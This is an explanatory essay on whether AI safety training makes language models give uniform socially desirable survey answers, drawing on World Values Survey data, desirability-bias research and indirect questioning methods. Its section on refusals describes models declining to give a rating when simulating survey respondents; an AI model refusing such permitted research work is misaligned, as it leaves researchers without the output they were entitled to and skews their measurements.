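# Does Safety Training Push Language Models Toward Socially Desirable Answers That Erase Cultural Differences?

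## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that one expects others to approve of. Survey researchers have worried about it since at least the 1950s because it leads people to under-report tax evasion and over-report voting, for example. More recently, the same concern has been raised about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Social scientists have begun to use these models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and people in many countries ask them for advice. Developers train the models to avoid harmful, offensive or discriminatory output. This training may lead a model to give the same approved answer to a sensitive question for every country, so that its output no longer reflects real differences in values.

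A question from the World Values Survey (WVS) illustrates the worry. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the survey in 1981, and its teams have since worked in more than 120 societies. Its seventh wave, from about 2017 to 2022, contributed data from 66 countries and territories to the European Values Study's *Joint EVS/WVS* dataset. Using that wave's questionnaire, interviewers asked whether each action on a list, including "For a man to beat his wife", can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

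Answers differ considerably between countries. In the World Values Survey (2024) files, 87% of respondents in the United States chose 1, and the average is 1.4. In the Philippines, 47% chose 1, 9% chose 10, and the average is 3.4. Neither average is weighted to correct for uneven sampling. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports averages of 3.44 for Kenya, 2.31 for Bangladesh and 2.23 for Nigeria, whereas one tuned model in the same study answered 1 for every simulated person in every country.

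The model had a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person from a given country. Its task was to predict what Kenyans or Bangladeshis tell interviewers, so a row of 1s is wrong, even though most readers will think that 1 is the right answer to the moral question.

### Social desirability bias in people

Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, define social desirability bias as a systematic gap between a person's true attitude and the answer that person gives when expecting others to judge it against a norm. The norm is the person's own estimate of what people in their group think one ought to say. Departing from the norm and misreporting both have drawbacks, which the respondent weighs against each other. The drawbacks of departing may be material, such as a fine or a lost benefit, or they may be embarrassment in front of others or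 an unflattering picture of oneself.

Social desirability bias is easiest to see where researchers can check answers against records. In a study of business taxes in Uganda that Bursztyn and colleagues review, 85% of tax evaders did not admit to evasion when researchers asked them directly. Across the studies in the review, very few people confess to things they have not done. Researchers have no records of attitudes, such as whether a respondent in Manila truly thinks wife-beating is sometimes justifiable, so evidence about hidden attitudes has to be indirect.

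Psychologists usually split the bias into two components, following Paulhus's *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*. Impression management is a deliberate attempt to look good to others. In self-deceptive enhancement, people sincerely report an inflated view of themselves. Paulhus also compared answers given anonymously and publicly. Scores rose most in public on the questionnaires most closely tied to impression management, which fits the idea that impression management needs an audience. *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity* (Bou Malham and Saucier, 2016) describes impression management as claiming to be a saint, because it mostly concerns morality, and self-deceptive enhancement as claiming to be a hero, because it mostly concerns competence.

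The split is well supported, though some studies in *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* find other structures. The questionnaires also confound style with content, an old problem that the Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* page lists as unsolved. An unusually honest person and someone faking unusual honesty can get the same score.

Bou Malham and Saucier add that a person has to know what the local culture approves of to give the desirable answer: "You cannot fake what you do not first know." A socially desirable answer in Nairobi is therefore evidence of knowledge about Nairobi, and someone who applies Boston's norms there will get it wrong.

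*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, treats a trait in a model as a systematic pattern of responses and makes no claim about an inner state behind it. Under this definition, social desirability bias in a model is a measurable tendency to give approved answers, whatever causes it. The human theory still helps in looking for the cause. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that people shade an answer only if they have an audience in mind, think this audience can learn their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. For a model, the closest equivalent to this audience is the set of raters and written rules that its developers used in training.

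### How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers train it on a very large collection of books, articles and websites, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its predictions improve. The result is called a base model, and it does little besides continue text. Given the start of an interview with a Kenyan farmer, it will produce a plausible next line, and over many runs the lines will vary.

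Everything developers do to the model after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. After SFT, the model tends to reply to a prompt instead of continuing its text as the base model would.

Preference optimisation often follows. Developers collect two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters pick the one they like better. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a term that keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. Developers can also write down principles and have a model, instead of a human rater, judge which answer fits them better.

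Some recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Ziaei follows one such recipe, Tulu 3, through all its stages, which are SFT, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Tulu 3 models are openly available and built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base.

Safety training, the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful, offensive or discriminatory output, usually has no stage of its own. Some of the example answers in SFT are polite refusals or careful treatments of a delicate subject. In preference optimisation, raters may have instructions to mark down offensive answers, and written principles may forbid discrimination. Suppose a rater sees two replies in the voice of a Kenyan man to the question about wife-beating, one saying "never" and one giving a 4. A rater who judges for harm will pick "never", whether the man is Kenyan,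 Bangladeshi or German. Enough choices like that could train the model to give the same answer for every country. The training pairs need not come from surveys, because what a model learns on one kind of prompt often carries over to others.

Safety training is hard to isolate because comparing a base model with the finished assistant measures the effect of all post-training at once. That includes training unrelated to harm, such as training to be brief or to commit to a single confident answer. A clean test would train two copies of the same base model in the same way, except that only one would receive the safety examples.

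### Two ways for differences to disappear

People who say that a model "flattens" cultures may mean that it shrinks the differences between countries or that it shrinks the disagreement within each country. The average American and Filipino answers are 2.0 points apart. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread within a country, is about 1.4 in the American file and 3.0 in the Philippine one. If the two countries are pooled with equal weight, the difference between them accounts for only about 15% of the variance in answers. Disagreement among Americans and among Filipinos accounts for the rest.

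A model can preserve differences between countries while losing disagreement within them, or the reverse. If every simulated Filipino answered 3 and every simulated American answered 1, the countries would still differ, but nobody would disagree with anyone from their own country. If the model instead produced the same mixture of 1s, 4s and 10s for both countries, people within each country would disagree, but the two countries would be indistinguishable.

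Ziaei measures within-country spread with dispersion retention, which is the standard deviation of the model's simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, averaged over every combination of country and question. A value of 1 means the model keeps the human spread, 0 means all simulated people in a country answer alike, and anything above 1 means they vary more than real people do. A value of 0.5 means the model keeps half the standard deviation, or a quarter of the variance. Because the ratio is calculated within each country, it does not directly measure differences between countries. A model that gave the same mixture of answers for Kenya and Germany could still average near 1.

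An average that lies too close to the approved answer does not by itself show flattening. If a model's answers ran one point too high for every country, each national average would be wrong, but the differences between countries would be unchanged. The ends of the scale complicate this a little. Because the scale stops at 1, the American average of 1.4 can fall by at most 0.4, while the Philippine average can fall by 2.4. So on a question where most people already give the approved answer, a strong push toward it will bring the national averages closer together even if the push is the same everywhere.

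### The four links of the claim

The claim that safety training erases cultural differences joins four statements, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

1. There is a pressure: on sensitive topics, models lean toward approved answers more than an accurate portrayal of people would.
2. Safety training causes the pressure, as opposed to the text the base model learned from, the rest of post-training, or the way a researcher phrased the prompt.
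3. The pressure removes differences between countries. It could instead move all countries by the same amount, or move each toward its own local norm.
4. The differences between countries in human surveys, against which researchers judge the models, are real differences in values.

Some of the differences between countries in the World Values Survey (WVS) may reflect how people were surveyed. The WVS questionnaire has interviewers explain that there are no right or wrong answers and that participation is anonymous, but people did not answer under the same conditions everywhere. According to the WVS description of the data, most countries used face-to-face interviews, while Canada and the Netherlands used web questionnaires, Australia used web and post, and the United States combined web and telephone. Blair and colleagues expect bias to depend on such conditions, since a person typing alone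 has a different audience from a person speaking to a stranger.

For Kenya, the figure itself looks unreliable. The World Values Survey (2023) lists its Kenyan fieldwork as 2021 to 2022. In a separate 2021 survey in Kenya (Afrobarometer, 2025), 82% of respondents said that men are "never justified" in beating their wives, 11% said "sometimes" and 7% said "always". If everyone who said "never" had chosen 1 on the ten-point scale and everyone else had chosen 10, the average would be only about 2.6, well below the 3.44 in the WVS data.

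The two scales are not equivalent, and some people who would choose 2 or 3 out of ten may well say "never" when they have only three options, which could explain part of the gap. For this to explain all of it, the people who said "never" would have to average about 2 on the ten-point scale even if every other Kenyan chose 10, which seems unlikely. Kenya's share of "never" answers in the Afrobarometer looks closer to the United States' share than to the Philippines'. So some of the distance between Kenya and other countries in the WVS probably comes from the survey instrument.

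Other evidence, though, suggests that the answers reflect something real. Serrano Montilla (2020), who analysed attitudes to partner violence in WVS samples from 54 countries, cites research in which societies that justify such violence more also tend to have higher rates of it. This supports the general pattern but doesn't show that any one country's figure is accurate.

### A simple model of the pull

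A small formula helps in keeping the four links apart:

reported answer = own position + *w* × (approved position − own position)

Here *w* is the strength of the pull. At *w* = 0 people report exactly what they think, and at *w* = 1 they repeat the approved answer. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the trade-off between honesty and approval without giving a formula, and this straight line is about the simplest version. It follows if the penalties for misreporting and for departing from the norm both grow with the square of the distance, and the respondent picks the answer with the lowest total penalty, with weight *w* on the norm and 1 − *w* on honesty.

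In *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability*, Stocké tested the prediction that a large *w* requires a strong wish for approval, a clear difference in how desirable the options seem, and a lack of privacy, all at once. The results fitted this prediction, so *w* should be close to zero if any of the three is missing.

For illustration, suppose that people's actual views are at 3 on a ten-point scale in one country and at 7 in another.

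| Case | Country A | Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own positions | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Human respondents, *w* = 0.3, local norms of 2 and 9 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Language model, *w* = 0.5, one norm of 9 for both | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Language model, *w* = 0.5, local norms of 2 and 9 | 2.5 | 8 | 5.5 |

The human respondents shade their answers toward their own country's norm, and the gap between the countries grows from 4 to 4.9 because each norm is more extreme than the people's actual views. The model with a single norm of 9 moves both countries upward, but country A starts much further from 9 and so moves more, which shrinks the gap to 2. If the same model has local norms and an equally strong pull, the gap widens to 5.5. Strong pressure toward approved answers therefore does not necessarily flatten differences between countries, because the effect depends on whether the model has one norm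 or many.

When *w* is the same in both countries, the reported gap equals (1 − *w*) times the real gap plus *w* times the gap between the norms. With a single norm the last term is zero, so the gap shrinks to a fraction 1 − *w* of its size, wherever the norm lies. Within a country, if everyone is pulled equally toward the same local norm, the standard deviation of their answers falls to 1 − *w* of what it was. In the last row of the table, the gap between the countries grows while the spread within each is cut in half. A study that measured only dispersion retention would report a severe loss there and miss that the countries had moved apart.

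The formula also shows that bias in the human survey can make a model look worse or better than it is. A researcher sees only the reported gap of 4.9, not the real gap of 4, and so concludes that the single-norm model kept 41% of the difference, when it kept 50%. If the human respondents had instead shared one norm of 9, they would have reported 4.8 and 7.6, a gap of 2.8, and the model would seem to have kept 71%.

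Unequal pulls are more troublesome because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that people in two countries all truly hold a position of 5 and share a norm of 9, but *w* is 0.1 in the country where they answer privately on the web and 0.5 in the country where they answer to an interviewer. They will report 5.4 and 7, a gap of 1.6 points.

The formula cannot recover *w* from direct answers alone. The single-norm model gave 6 and 8, but a model with no pull would give the same answers if, because of its training text, it incorrectly represented the two countries as being at 6 and 8. Only the first model has correct information about the countries that does not appear in its answers.

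Blair and colleagues assume that each human respondent has a single true position from which an answer can depart, and they say that their theory does not apply without one. It is unclear what would count as a language model's true position, since a model can answer as a Kenyan woman in one conversation and a German man in the next. In practice, a researcher has to pick a stand-in, such as the base model's answer to the same prompt or the model's answer to a less direct question, and the estimated pull toward socially desirable answers will depend on that choice.

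### Refusals

A model may also decline to answer, for example by replying that violence is never acceptable and that it will not rate it on a scale. A refusal is a third outcome, distinct from a shifted or a faithful answer, and the formula does not account for it. Blair and colleagues likewise record nonresponse as a missing value. They point out that on taboo subjects, answering at all can be sensitive, whatever the answer is. On the question about wife-beating, only 26 of 2,596 people in the American file and 1 of 1,200 in the Philippine file gave no answer.

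How a researcher handles refusals can greatly change the result. For example, suppose five of ten simulated people from one country would answer 1 and the other five would answer 7, for an average of 4. If the model gives the 1s but refuses to give the 7s, and the researcher drops the refusals, the average becomes 1 and the spread becomes zero. The researcher would get the same figures if the model had moved everyone to the approved answer, even though no answer has changed. If the model refuses for everyone in one country and no one in another, the researcher can't calculate the gap between the two countries.

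Averages are therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate for each country. Ziaei excludes replies from which no number could be read, which removed 1,623 of 10,000 replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The excluded replies can include formatting errors as well as refusals.

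## How desirability bias differs between countries in human surveys

Researchers judge simulated respondents against surveys such as the WVS, so any bias in the human answers affects how the models are judged. Several decades of cross-national research suggest that people in different countries don't all shade their answers to the same degree and toward the same norm, so the bias may change the ranking of countries, which a uniform bias would preserve.

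Most of this research uses desirability scales, which are questionnaires that list virtues few people fully have and faults nearly everyone has, such as gossiping. People who claim the virtues and deny the faults score high, and researchers often take a high score as a sign that they also change their other answers to look better.

### Individualism, wealth and scores on desirability scales

The most common explanation for differences between countries is individualism, meaning how much people put their own goals ahead of their group's. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on it from about 0 to 100, with the United States near the top. *Social desirability in cross-cultural research* (Johnson and van de Vijver, 2003) reported less desirability bias in richer and more individualist countries.

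Van Hemert, van de Vijver and colleagues (2002) found the same for wealth in *Structural and functional equivalence of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire*, which compared national averages on the Lie scale, a desirability scale built into the personality test. These averages also correlated strongly with individualism across 23 countries (−0.68). However, averaging removes the variation within each country, so the differences between individuals from different countries could still be small.

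Bernardi (2006), in *Associations between Hofstede's cultural constructs and social desirability response bias*, studied 1,537 students in 12 countries. Desirability bias tended to be lower in more individualist countries and higher in countries with more uncertainty avoidance, Hofstede's measure of how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguity.

In *What is the relation between cultural orientation and socially desirable responding?*, Lalwani, Shavitt and Johnson (2006) argued that individualists and collectivists both present themselves favorably, but in different ways. Americans in their first study scored higher than Singaporeans on self-deceptive enhancement, the inflated view of one's own abilities, and lower on impression management. European Americans differed from Asian Americans in the same way, so national circumstances such as wealth can't be the whole explanation. In three more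 studies, Lalwani, Shrum and Chiu (2009) also found that individualism was associated with self-deceptive enhancement and collectivism with impression management.

The largest test supports only half of this. Steenkamp, de Jong and Baumgartner (2010), in *Socially Desirable Response Tendencies in Survey Research*, gave 20 items from Paulhus's questionnaire to 12,424 people in 26 countries. They used nationally representative samples, whereas most earlier work had used students. They distinguish the two components by topic, with one covering competence and status and the other covering morality and getting along with others. In their view, research has largely discredited the older idea that one component is sincere and the other deliberate. When experimenters ask people to fake competence, scores on both rise equally.

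As expected, people in individualist countries scored lower on the moral component. Between two countries 60 points apart on Hofstede's scale, roughly the distance between the United States and the Philippines, the estimated difference is a little under a third of the standard deviation within a country, after adjusting for personality, values and demographics. But people in individualist countries also scored lower on the competence component, where Lalwani, Shavitt and Johnson's account predicts higher scores. Differences between countries accounted for about 13% of the variance in moral scores and 32% in competence scores, and the rest was between people in the same country.

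*Enhancement and Denial in 20 Countries* (He, van de Vijver and colleagues, 2015) divides socially desirable responding into claiming virtues (enhancement) and denying faults (denial). Its participants, 3,471 university students, completed a shortened version of the 1960 Marlowe–Crowne scale. Differences between countries accounted for 17% of the variance in denial and 9% in enhancement. Denial tended to be lower in countries that scored higher on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (a correlation of −0.60). Enhancement had almost no correlation with the index.

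I would expect this to confirm the finding on wealth, but the published country scores look odd.

He and colleagues write that they reversed the scoring so that higher numbers mean more denial. If so, Singapore's average of 1.98 on the five-point scale means that students there readily agreed that they gossip, envy others, doubt their own abilities and let other people take their punishments, which is hard to believe. If the scores were not actually reversed, students in poorer countries admitted more faults, the opposite of the reported result on wealth. A scoring error would also explain why men seem to deny more than women in this study, whereas women scored higher on impression management for Bernardi and on the moral component for Steenkamp and colleagues. The Lie scale data are safer evidence for an effect of national wealth.

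### The strength of the pull and the approved answer

Culture affects both how strongly people adjust their answers and which answers they adjust toward. *Social Desirability Bias in Cross‐Cultural Ethics Research* (1993) makes the second point about ethical dilemmas, arguing that respondents draw on their own values and on what they think their society finds desirable.

Suppose an interviewer asks whether children should learn obedience at home. Privately, 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B would say yes. In each country, a quarter of the people who hold the socially disapproved view give the approved answer instead. If the approved answer is yes in A and no in B, the survey will show 70% and 30%, which doubles the gap from 20 points to 40. If the approved answer in B is instead yes, as in A, the survey will show 70% and 55%, which shrinks the gap to 15 points.

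Desirability scales are a poor guide to which of these cases applies, because the people who write the items decide what counts as a virtue. In He and colleagues' version of the Marlowe–Crowne scale, "I do things my way" is a positive self-description. It replaces an item about having insisted on one's own way, which is a fault in the original scale. A student who disagrees with the new item may be modest, or may come from a place where doing things one's own way isn't considered a virtue.

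On the wife-beating question, the American average is 1.4 and the Philippine average is 3.4. Suppose that people in both countries privately held the same views and felt pressure to answer "never", which is scored 1. Even if Filipinos reported their views exactly, Americans would have to move five-sixths of the way from their private views to "never" to produce this gap. The cross-national studies predict weaker pressure in the United States than in the Philippines, so a shared norm would more likely hide part of a real difference than create one. A more permissive local norm in the Philippines could still exaggerate the gap.

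### Interviewers, bystanders and the state

People also adjust their answers to whoever might hear them. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Procedural Bias* summarises a meta-analysis in which impression management was slightly lower when people took tests on a computer. A study by He and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 274 Chinese students who answered online and 100 who answered on paper. Neither group faced an interviewer, so this result offers little reassurance about the WVS, which compares face-to-face interviews in most countries with web questionnaires in a few.

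An interviewer in someone's home may also be unable to interview the respondent alone. According to *Cultural and Interviewer Effects on Interview Privacy*, an analysis of 14 countries, the rate of private interviews varies with a country's individualism and wealth, and between interviewers.

Mneimneh, Tourangeau and colleagues (2015), in *Cultural Variations in the Effect of Interview Privacy*, used 22,070 interviews from nine countries to examine how a third person's presence affects answers. It affected reports of suicidal behaviour and respondents' ratings of their marriages, but not reports of high blood pressure, asthma or arthritis. This suggests that the sensitivity of the topic matters, not just the distraction of having someone else in the room. The effect also depended on the country and on the respondent's need for social conformity. Two countries can therefore differ in bias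 because bystanders are more common in one of them, or because people there react to them more.

Evidence from the WVS is more limited. In *A Multilevel Analysis of the Relationship Between Survey-Interview Privacy and the Expression*, Goldstein-Greenwood (2021) analyzed WVS data from 47 countries and found tentative evidence that privacy is linked to how readily people voice opposition to government surveillance or a lack of confidence in the government and courts. Bystanders were not randomly assigned to interviews, and people who live in crowded homes may differ in their politics for other reasons.

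On political questions, people may also adjust their answers because they think the government will see them. In *The autocratic bias*, Tannenberg (2022) used more than 228,000 interviews in 37 African countries to compare people who believed the government had commissioned the survey with people who believed it was independent. In the working-paper version, *Autocratic trust bias*, which covered 36 countries, believing the government was behind the survey substantially changed answers about the state in more autocratic countries but not in more democratic ones. The belief made no difference to answers on innocuous, apolitical questions anywhere, which suggests that the effect was not due to general differences in how the two groups answer surveys.

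Shen and Truex (2021), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, are more sceptical about the role of fear. They compared how often people skip questions about the regime with how often they skip non-sensitive questions. In many autocracies the gap was no larger than in democracies, although it was larger under regimes that allow no electoral competition for the top office. They conclude that people in many autocracies may not find questions about the regime very sensitive. But their measure misses people who hide their opinions by falsely praising the government, because those people do answer the question.

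A web survey in China suggests that false praise for a regime can be common. Robinson and Tannenberg, in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, asked about support for the regime both directly and through list experiments, which hide each person's answer from the researcher. On all four measures, substantially more people expressed support when asked directly. No interviewer was present, so moving a survey online does not remove this bias when people think the authorities could trace their answers.

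All of this concerns politics. Kenyan or Filipino respondents have little reason to fear the state when they answer a question about divorce or wife-beating, and are more likely to worry about what the interviewer or their family will think.

### Whether the scales measure distortion

An honest person and someone faking honesty can get the same desirability score. Researchers therefore disagree about how much a high score, for a person or a country, reflects bias and how much it reflects good conduct.

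The dispute over what desirability scores measure affects how we interpret differences in moral attitudes. Bernardi, Delorey and colleagues, in *Evidence Of Social Desirability Response Bias In Ethics Research*, asked 1,048 business students in ten countries to judge questionable business practices. Desirability scores predicted their judgements more consistently than individualism, which was significant for only two of the questions. If the scores measure distortion, students with high scores were exaggerating their disapproval, but if they measure conscientiousness, those students may really have stricter standards.

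Steenkamp and colleagues found that agreeable and conscientious people score higher on the moral component, which is what we would expect if the scores partly reflect real conduct. But the respondents rated their own personalities, and people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire will probably do so on the other.

Ratings by friends or colleagues can help show whether desirability scales measure distortion or real conduct. If a scale measured only distortion, statistically removing it from people's self-descriptions should bring those descriptions closer to what others say about them. Since the 1980s, studies of this kind have usually found no improvement, or a worse match. Other studies have found that high scorers describe themselves more favourably than their friends' ratings or their test results warrant, which is consistent with distortion. Steenkamp and colleagues, who review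 both kinds of study, add that friends' ratings may contain some of the same flattery, so neither test is decisive. They conclude that the scales capture a mixture of conduct and distortion.

Experiments can show that people do distort their answers. Scores rise when researchers tell people to make a good impression, but this proves only that people can inflate their answers, not that they normally do. *Impression management in survey responding* (2011) comes closer to ordinary behaviour. Its main finding is that individualists' efforts to give appropriate answers are easier to disrupt than collectivists', apparently because managing an impression takes individualists more effort. Disruption should make little difference to someone who is simply reporting past conduct. The result for collectivists is harder to interpret, because answers that resist disruption could reflect a practised habit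 of presentation or could be accurate.

He et al. describe socially desirable responding as a culturally regulated way of amplifying one's answers to fit in. They warn that correcting for it can remove valid differences between cultures. This seems a good reason not to subtract desirability scores from WVS answers. But the uncorrected answers still aren't accurate, because amplification makes the differences between cultures look larger than the differences in people's private views.

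Van Hemert and colleagues found that the items of the Eysenck questionnaire group together differently across individuals within a country than across national averages, and the Lie scale was one of the two scales responsible. So even if a high Lie score means that a Dutch person answers less truthfully, a high national average doesn't necessarily mean that people in that country do.

### The same scale in different languages

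Comparing national averages also assumes that each item means the same thing everywhere. He and colleagues checked this by comparing how the items grouped together in each country with how they grouped in the pooled data. They counted 0.90 on an index of similarity as acceptable. Bulgaria reached only 0.50 for enhancement, so they dropped the country. Five other countries (Indonesia, Israel, Portugal, Romania and Spain) fell slightly below 0.90 on at least one component but stayed in the analysis.

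Students with the same overall denial score responded differently in different countries to two statements about faults, "I am irritated by people who ask favors" and "I say things that hurt others' feelings". Jia He and colleagues suspect that "irritated" and "hurt" have different connotations in different languages. They removed both statements, which left four items with a reliability of 0.54, low enough that much of the difference between students' scores is noise.

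The comparison between the United States and Singapore has a similar weakness, even though both samples could answer in English. In *A Cross-Nations, Cross-Cultures, and Cross-Conditions Analysis*, Li and Reb tested whether Paulhus's questionnaire works the same way for students in those two countries and found only weak evidence that it does. The gap that Lalwani, Shavitt and Johnson reported may therefore not be a difference in the amount of bias. Steenkamp and colleagues used a statistical model that does not require every item to behave identically in every country, which is a reason to give their results more weight.

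Other habits of answering can look like desirability bias. *Survey Response Styles Across Cultures* (2012) discusses two that vary between cultures: agreeing with whatever the question states and choosing the ends of the scale. Every item in He and colleagues' questionnaire is an affirmative statement, so a student who tends to agree will seem to claim more virtues and deny fewer faults. The WVS questions about what is justifiable use a scale from 1 to 10, so people who favor the ends would answer 1 instead of 2 and 10 instead of 9, which would exaggerate the disagreement within a country.

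### What this means for the WVS as a benchmark

The WVS records what people were willing to say under local conditions, and local norms shaped some of those answers. A model whose answers differ from the WVS may therefore be further from people's private opinions than the survey is, or closer to them.

Desirability bias could push answers to the wife-beating question in either direction. A Kenyan man who expects the interviewer to disapprove may report less tolerance than he feels. If most respondents were like him, a model that answers 1 for everyone would be even further from private opinion than it is from the WVS average. A woman whose husband is listening may report more tolerance than she feels, so the model's 1 could be closer to her own view than her recorded answer is. We can't tell from the national average which kind of respondent is more common.

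How much the survey's biases matter depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. Ziaei's models had to predict what people tell interviewers, so the WVS is the right target for them, biases included. Comparing the same model before and after safety training doesn't require an unbiased survey either, because any convergence between the countries it simulates shows up in its own answers. The biases are a serious problem for the claim that training erased a difference in what people actually value, because that claim requires an estimate of private opinion, which direct questions alone can't provide.

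## How indirect questions recover answers people hide

Survey researchers can get closer to people's private opinions by asking questions in a way that prevents anyone, including the researchers, from knowing what any one person answered. Blair and colleagues argue that people change their answers only when they think their audience can learn them, and indirect questions weaken that belief. Researchers can then estimate only the share of a group that holds a view. The estimate is much noisier than one from a direct question, and it depends on people following some odd instructions.

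### Randomised response and the crosswise model

In Stanley Warner's 1965 randomised response technique, respondents add noise to their own answers. For example, the interviewer hands over ten cards. Seven carry the sensitive statement "A man is sometimes justified in beating his wife" and three carry its opposite, "A man is never justified in beating his wife". The respondent draws a card, keeps it hidden and says only "true" or "false", so the interviewer doesn't know which statement the answer refers to.

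Let *p* be the probability of drawing the sensitive statement (0.7 here), π the share of people who hold the view, and λ the share who say "true". People who hold the view say "true" when they draw the sensitive statement, and everyone else says "true" when they draw its opposite:

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

If 42% of respondents say "true", then π = (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.30, so 30% hold the view.

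Only half of the people who said "true" in this example hold the view, so the answer reveals little about any one respondent. If nine cards in ten were sensitive, 79% of them would hold it. More privacy means less precision, because dividing by 2*p* − 1 magnifies chance variation in λ, and at *p* = 0.5 the answers carry no information. With 1,000 respondents and *p* = 0.7, the standard error is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for honest answers to a direct question.

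*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a more general version of the formula. It works with any randomising device, provided the researcher knows the rates at which people with the trait and people without it say "yes", and those rates differ. In a common design, respondents toss a coin, say "yes" if it lands on heads, and answer truthfully if it lands on tails. Half of them say "yes" because of the coin, so π = 2λ − 1.

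The crosswise model uses a second question instead of cards or coins. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, give the example of asking people whether they are active members of the Egyptian Muslim Brotherhood and whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. Respondents say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Warner's formula still applies, with *p* now the share of people whose mothers have birthdays in those months (about 0.16) and λ the share who answer "same". Neither answer looks like an admission, whereas with a coin a nervous respondent can avoid seeming to admit anything by saying "no" whatever the toss shows.

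### List experiments

A list experiment hides a sensitive statement among harmless ones. After Kenya's 2007 election, interviewers read one randomly chosen group a list of four things that might have happened during the campaign, such as meeting a politician. Another group heard the same list plus "You received money from a party or politician". Interviewers asked both groups how many of the things had happened, not which ones. The first group averaged 1.73 and the second 1.93, in the counts that Blair and colleagues reproduce from this survey. Apart from chance, only the extra item can explain the difference, so about 20% of respondents had received money.

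A third group's extra item was having voted for a party because of its money. The same calculation gives about 23%, which is impossible because it exceeds the share who had received any money, but the discrepancy is well within sampling error. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends almost nine points either way.

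Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Comparing groups is harder still. In a study of 2,000 people, the true difference between two groups must exceed 20 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Sample size is less of a constraint in *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026), which uses list experiments on language models.

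Researchers can reduce the noise by giving each person two lists, one with the sensitive statement and one without, which halves the variance. They can also pair harmless items so that few people would agree with both, which keeps most counts near the middle. One American study paired paying union dues with donating to the conservative Tea Party movement.

List experiments assume that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others, and that people count the sensitive one honestly. If someone agrees with every statement, their count reveals all their answers. The method also can't correct self-deception, because respondents still know what they are counting.

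### Third-person questions

In a third-person question, the interviewer might ask what the average Kenyan thinks about a man beating his wife. Respondents can then voice an unpopular opinion without admitting that they share it. Robert Fisher tested this kind of question in *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993). Across three studies, it reduced social desirability bias on topics open to social influence and made no significant difference on socially neutral ones. Fisher concluded that respondents project their own views onto the person in the question.

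But respondents may answer an indirect question literally, by reporting what they think others believe. A woman who rejects wife-beating but thinks most Kenyans accept it should say that the average Kenyan accepts it. A man who accepts it and projects his view onto others will give the same answer. Fisher's pattern doesn't fully separate these cases, because people may well believe that others behave worse than they themselves do on sensitive subjects, and they have less reason to believe it on neutral ones.

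People can also badly misjudge what others think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. Asking them about the average Saudi man would therefore have overstated opposition to women working.

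If WVS interviewers asked third-person questions, differences between countries would partly reflect what people believe about their compatriots. The answers could still help estimate the local norm, though what people think others believe can differ from what they think people should say.

### A vote with a known result

Researchers can rarely check these methods, because there are no records of private opinion. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) checked them against the results of a secret ballot. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an anti-abortion amendment to declare that life begins at conception. A poll taken a day earlier found that 44% of likely voters planned to vote no, but 57.6% of voters did, and the amendment failed. Some people in this conservative state apparently preferred to hide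 that they planned to vote no.

Rosenfeld and colleagues telephoned people in 19 counties whom the public voter file listed as having voted. In those counties, 65.3% of the votes were against the amendment, but only 30.5% of respondents said they had voted no when asked directly. Among respondents who said how they had voted, the figure was 40%.

Before the direct question, most respondents answered through one or two of three indirect methods: a list experiment, randomised response with a coin, and an endorsement experiment. In the endorsement experiment, people rated the state's governor, and half first heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. If hearing this lowered his rating, the researchers inferred opposition to the amendment.

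| Method | Average error in the county "no" vote, in points | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −24 | 19% |
| List experiment | −15 | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +7 | 0.3% |
| Randomised response | +4 | 13% |

These errors remain after weighting for differences between respondents and voters. For all counties together, the simple list estimate was 43.8% (confidence interval 31% to 57%), barely more accurate than the direct question. The list also failed a check of its assumptions, because the counts implied that a negative share of respondents held one combination of views.

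Randomised response came much closer to the true "no" vote of 65.3%. With the coin, 68.5% of those who answered said "yes", from which the formula estimates that 37% voted yes and 63% voted no.

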